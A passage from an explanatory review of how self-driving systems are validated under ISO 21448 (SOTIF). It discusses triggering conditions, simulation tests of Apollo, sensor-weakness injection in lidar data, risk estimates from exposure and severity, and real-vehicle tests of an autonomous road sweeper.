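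Apollo reacted late in all three runs, including the one it passed. In run A it detected the lane change when the oncoming car was 30 m away and braked fairly gently. In run B it detected the change at 25 m and had to brake hard. Zhu compared Apollo's predicted paths with the car's movements and found two weaknesses. The predicted path deviated from the car's actual heading, and Apollo acted only once that path crossed the area it planned to drive through. She argues that the software should have predicted the manoeuvre, because a stopped vehicle in the only oncoming lane is a common reason to pull out.

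The nominal run makes this diagnosis more convincing, since Apollo could evidently follow a car along that road. But the experiment is small, and experts picked the three pairs of values by hand, so one collision in three runs is not a failure rate. The overtaking car held a constant speed, whereas a human driver might have braked or pulled back in. The condition also added two vehicles at once, and no run contained only the halted one, so the evidence that the overtaking car was the cause comes more from the predicted paths than from the comparison of results.

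Zhu's larger trial shows that her rules can be applied to varied material, such as heavy snow and tandem cyclists as long as a car. She did not simulate the 94 compatible pairs, so it is unknown how many of those scenarios would reveal a weakness.

### Confirming a condition

In the evaluation process that Zhu derives from ISO 21448, one failed test is enough to confirm a potential triggering condition. Developers then estimate the risk from the severity of the failure and how often the scenario occurs, and compare the total risk with an acceptance criterion set beforehand.

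| Test results for a condition | Risk | Change to the vehicle | Next round of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| All passed | Acceptable | None | Fewer runs, or as many with values chosen differently |
| At least one failed | Acceptable | None | Values chosen differently, possibly with more runs |
| At least one failed | Unacceptable | Modify the function | Repeat the failed tests and add others |

None of these outcomes dismisses the condition. If Zhu had run only variant A, the overtaking car would have looked harmless.

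Experts can confirm some triggering conditions without a test. For example, they can reject a design if developers know that its detection algorithm often fails in rain and the vehicle is meant for a rainy region. Engineers can also discover a condition when the vehicle fails a nominal scenario. They then look for the unknown condition in that scenario, add it to the catalogue and start a new round of development.

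Developers must also decide how much testing is enough. Zhu mentions a possible target in which each potential condition appears in at least one test and the tests together produce few hazardous events. This target can be very weak. In her imagined catalogue, 100 conditions fit 50 nominal scenarios each, so one test per condition would cover 2 per cent of the 5,000 combinations. In her invented example with the roadworks beacon, only one of the three nominal scenarios revealed the problem, so a team that tested one at random would have had at most a one-in-three chance of finding it.

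Nobody has validated the process on a large scale. Zhu expects difficulties when one company develops the driving system and another integrates it into a vehicle, because the design must go back to the developer after each failure in a nominal scenario. Companies may also be unwilling to delay all other tests until the vehicle passes every nominal scenario.

### Injecting the weakness itself

Sensors played no part in Apollo's collision. Expósito Jiménez and colleagues did study sensors, but no longer wanted to start from a list of conditions. In their 2023 tool-suite paper, they explain that the real world contains infinitely many triggering conditions, too many to cover by hand. They planned to capture most of these conditions through the resulting weaknesses in perception.

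Three of the original method's five authors, with a new colleague, tried this in 2024 in *Safety of the Intended Functionality Validation for Automated Driving Systems*. They list seven general sensor weaknesses and describe how to imitate several of them in lidar data:

| Weakness | Possible causes | Change to the lidar data |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter range | Snowfall, fog | Delete distant points |
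| Disturbing light | Mirrors, water on the street | Add random points |
| Misalignment | Wrong calibration, gravel roads, potholes | Move the sensor |
| Lower accuracy | Dirt on the sensor, occlusion | Add noise |
| Slower processing | Urban driving | Add random objects |

The group tested two of these, range and accuracy. In the range tests, collisions were as frequent as hazardous behaviour, with a rate of 0.66 at 30 m. The precision of that figure depends on the number of runs. Two collisions in three runs would be compatible with a true rate from about 9 to 99 per cent, while 66 in 100 would narrow this to between 56 and 75 per cent.

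With added noise, the vehicle collided only at the highest density. The thresholds for both weaknesses are for a driving system from 2024 or earlier and may not hold for a current vehicle.

This approach has the advantage that one test can stand for many conditions. A run with a lidar range of 30 m represents fog, snow, a dirty cover and any other cause of that range, including causes nobody has thought of. Engineers can also set a requirement for a vehicle, such as a range of more than 30 m in any weather, before they know everything that could reduce the range.

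But the test doesn't show the engineers how to meet the requirement, since a wiper would help against dirt but not fog. It also doesn't show how often the range drops that far. Deleting lidar points doesn't make the road slippery, so a vehicle that passes at 45 m might still crash in snow that shortens its view to 45 m and lengthens its braking distance. Shortening the lidar's range also would not have revealed Apollo's late prediction, which occurred with perfect information.

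The researchers also describe injections modelled on one specific condition, such as snowfall in lidar data or rain in camera images. These injections restore the link to a cause, but they require a separate model for each condition and each type of sensor.

Measurements with real sensors can help link named conditions to the results of injection tests. *Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP* reports tests of a long-range radar and a front camera. Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates the safety of new cars, defines "robustness layers" as extra conditions in its crash-avoidance tests for 2026. The researchers measured detection range and errors in position and speed with and without these layers, and the effect of each layer separately. Engineers could use such data to work out which conditions reduce a sensor's detection range to the level at which an injection test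 found collisions. The study covers perception only, so it can't show how a whole car would respond.

### From failure rates to risk

A car that always crashes at a sensing range of 15 m may still be acceptable if its range almost never drops to 15 m. The 2024 group therefore multiplied the failure rate by exposure and severity. Exposure is the probability that the sensor is impaired to the given level, and severity reflects the injuries to the driver and passengers. For the levels at which failures occurred, the figures in *Safety of the Intended Functionality Validation for Automated Driving Systems* are:

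| Sensing range | Exposure | Failure rate | Severity | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 0.0498 | 0.66 | 0.0123 | 0.00040 |
| 20 m | 0.0183 | 1.00 | 0.0384 | 0.00070 |
| 15 m | 0.0067 | 1.00 | 0.0384 | 0.00026 |

The tests produced the failure rates, but the exposures appear to come from an assumed curve. Each exposure equals e⁻ᵏ, where k is the number of the level, from 0 for a range of 80 m to 5 for 15 m. Exposures calculated from weather records would be unlikely to fit a formula so exactly. Taken literally, the exposures mean that the lidar's range is 20 m or less for 1.8 per cent of driving time, or about one hour in 55.

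On this curve, each level is 37 per cent as common as the one before. The next table shows how the risk changes with that percentage if the researchers' failure rates and severities stay the same. The numbers are multiplied by a million to make them easier to read.

| Each level compared with the one before | Risk at 30 m | Risk at 20 m | Risk at 15 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61 per cent as common | 1,811 | 5,193 | 3,149 |
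| 37 per cent (published) | 404 | 703 | 259 |
| 14 per cent | 20 | 13 | 2 |

In the last row, the highest risk is one thirty-fifth of the published maximum, and it occurs at 30 m instead of 20 m. If short ranges were this rare, an engineer who used the published curve would concentrate on the wrong range.

The exposure also depends on how finely the testers divide the scale. If they had added a level at 50 m, the 20 m range would have become level 5. The formula would have reduced its exposure and its risk by 63 per cent, with no change in the weather or the vehicle.

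Weather statistics may not be detailed enough to replace the curve. The lowest visibility class in the same paper runs from 0 to 61 m. Even if a lidar's range equalled the visibility, all the tested ranges from 60 m down to 15 m would fall into this one class.

A better estimate would add up the causes. Suppose 1 per cent of driving takes place in dense fog, which cuts the range to 20 m or less for a twentieth of that time. Another 0.5 per cent takes place with a dirty sensor, which does so for a tenth of the time. If the two never coincide and nothing else matters, the exposure is

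0.01 × 0.05 + 0.005 × 0.1 = 0.001

The risk at 20 m is then about 0.00004 instead of 0.0007. This calculation needs a list of conditions, which the injection method was supposed to make unnecessary. Engineers can test the vehicle without the list, but they need at least the most common causes to estimate the risk well.

The severity figure is also incomplete. In the noise tests, the vehicle behaved hazardously in every run at densities from 0.75 to 2.99 per cent, but the published risk is zero because there were no collisions and so the severity was zero. If the hazardous behaviour was sudden braking, a test without a following car would have missed the harm.

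Once they have a risk figure, developers can fix the problem, accept the risk or investigate further. If they accept a risk of at most 0.0001 at a range of 20 m, the published figure is seven times too high, and they would have to improve the vehicle or restrict its domain. With the exposure from the fog and dirt example, the risk is less than half the limit, so they could accept it. If they don't know which exposure is right, they need data on weather and sensors. More crash simulations at 20 m won't help, because the failure rate there is already 1.00.

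ISO 21448 gives little help in setting such numbers. Putze (2023), in *Towards a Quantitative SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, examined what the standard requires or suggests about quantitative validation, and aimed to adjust its risk terms and suggest improvements. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) write that the standard "offers minimal quantitative guidance", and work backwards from an acceptance criterion to requirements for perception. In a simple version using the lidar figures, dividing a risk limit of 0.0001 by a severity of 0.0384 gives 0.0026, so the range may drop to 20 m or less during at most 0.26 per cent of driving. Sensor developers can work with that requirement more easily than with a limit on injuries.

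### Twenty conditions on a campus road

The oldest of these experiments also covered the most conditions, and it used a real vehicle. In *An Ontology-based Method to Identify Triggering Conditions for Perception Insufficiency*, Xing, Jia and colleagues (2022) tested a self-driving road sweeper that their team at Tongji University had developed. It was a Level 3 vehicle, meaning it drove itself under limited conditions. A front camera recognised pedestrians and cyclists, and two lidars detected kerbs and other obstacles. The software did not combine data from the two types of sensor.

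The researchers built two ontologies, which are structured vocabularies of things and the relations between them, to find candidate triggering conditions. One lists possible sources of trouble, such as pedestrians, leaves and rain, and the other lists the stages of perception, from sending out a laser pulse to classifying an object. They then paired the sources with the stages, assuming the worst case for each property. For instance, a cardboard box made of very unreflective material would weaken the returning laser light. This produced 87 conditions from seven sources.

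The team tested 20 of them on a campus road, 13 for the camera and seven for the lidar. Before that, they ran a control test three times with ordinary pedestrians and obstacles to check that the functions worked.

| Outcome | Camera conditions | Lidar conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Near collision, safety driver intervened | 0 | 2 |
| Risky behaviour after a wrong classification | 6 | 0 |
| Hesitant braking for a pedestrian | 5 | 0 |
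| Unintended behaviour without a hazard | 1 | 1 |
| No effect | 1 | 4 |

The first two rows make up the eight conditions that Xing and colleagues count as triggering risky behaviour. They describe the two near collisions inconsistently. In the text, they call both collisions and attribute one to a thin rod sticking out over the road, but in the results table they attribute it to a dark cloth over the kerb. The other involved water droplets on the lidar, which is serious because the sweeper was supposed to operate in light rain.

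The 20 tested conditions, eight of which triggered risky behaviour in this vehicle, may not be representative of all 87. The researchers had graded the conditions by likelihood and importance, but say only that they chose 20 "typical" ones. If they favoured conditions that looked likely to trigger risky behaviour, the share among the other 67 could be much lower than 40 per cent. Without assumptions about how they chose, the results show only that between 8 and 75 of the 87 conditions trigger such behaviour. Even a random sample of 20 would have left a wide range for the overall share, from about 19 to 64 per cent.

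The share also depends on how finely the researchers divided the list. Four of the 20 conditions involve a pedestrian partly hidden by traffic barrels or signs, and two of those four led to risky behaviour. If the researchers had merged the four into one condition, the result would have been seven out of 17.

The tests are more useful for finding weaknesses than for estimating percentages. In all six wrong classifications, the camera did not recognise the pedestrian, the lidar reported a stationary obstacle, and the sweeper tried to steer around a person who might walk into its path. Stopping for any obstacle that might be a person could address all the triggers, even though they were as different as low sunlight, a skateboard and leaves on the camera. The leaves also revealed a second weakness, since the sweeper kept driving without detecting that its camera was partly covered.

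Six conditions led to one problem, which supports the idea behind injecting weaknesses. But the named conditions are still useful, because a tester who shortened the lidar's range would not have found that the sweeper fails to recognise people on skateboards.

The sweeper drove slowly on a private road, and its lidar had only 16 laser channels. Xing and colleagues attribute the missed rod partly to the lidar's coarse resolution and low position. The results therefore apply to an earlier type of system, and a current robotaxi with overlapping sensors might pass many of the same tests. The test method can still be used on any newer vehicle.

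### At equal cost

No published study appears to give condition-based, random and search-based testing the same budget on the same driving system. *Navigating the Edge with the State-of-the-Art Insights into Corner Case Identification* (2025), a review of unusual driving situations, cites an empirical comparison whose title names only two strategies, combinatorial and search-based testing. Hodge and colleagues compared their search with two random generators, and none of the three started from a list of conditions. According to *SafePlanner* (2026), earlier work on generating scenarios often lacks a specific focus on SOTIF, and its methods had not been applied to commercial-grade driving systems.

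Zhu calls tests based on difficult conditions more efficient than exploring the whole space of scenarios. That is plausible, but exhaustive exploration is a weak baseline, because a good search doesn't explore the whole space either.

Suppose a condition occurs in one drive out of 10,000 and makes the vehicle fail half the time. A tester who samples drives as they occur in traffic needs 20,000 drives on average to see one such failure, while a tester who has the condition on a list and stages it directly needs an average of two runs. But if the condition is missing from the list, the second tester may never find it, however many runs they do.

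The share of failures in a random sample of traffic also estimates how often the vehicle would fail in service. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) treats driving for distance as such a sample, a random sequence of scenarios drawn from the domain as often as they naturally occur. Eight failures among 20 chosen conditions can't provide that estimate, because the conditions weren't drawn at their natural frequency.

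A fair comparison would include the hours experts spend on lists and workshops as well as computing time. It would also count distinct weaknesses instead of failed runs. Otherwise, a search that produced 50 collisions from one planning error would score higher than a list that produced three collisions from three different errors, even though the list revealed more errors to fix.
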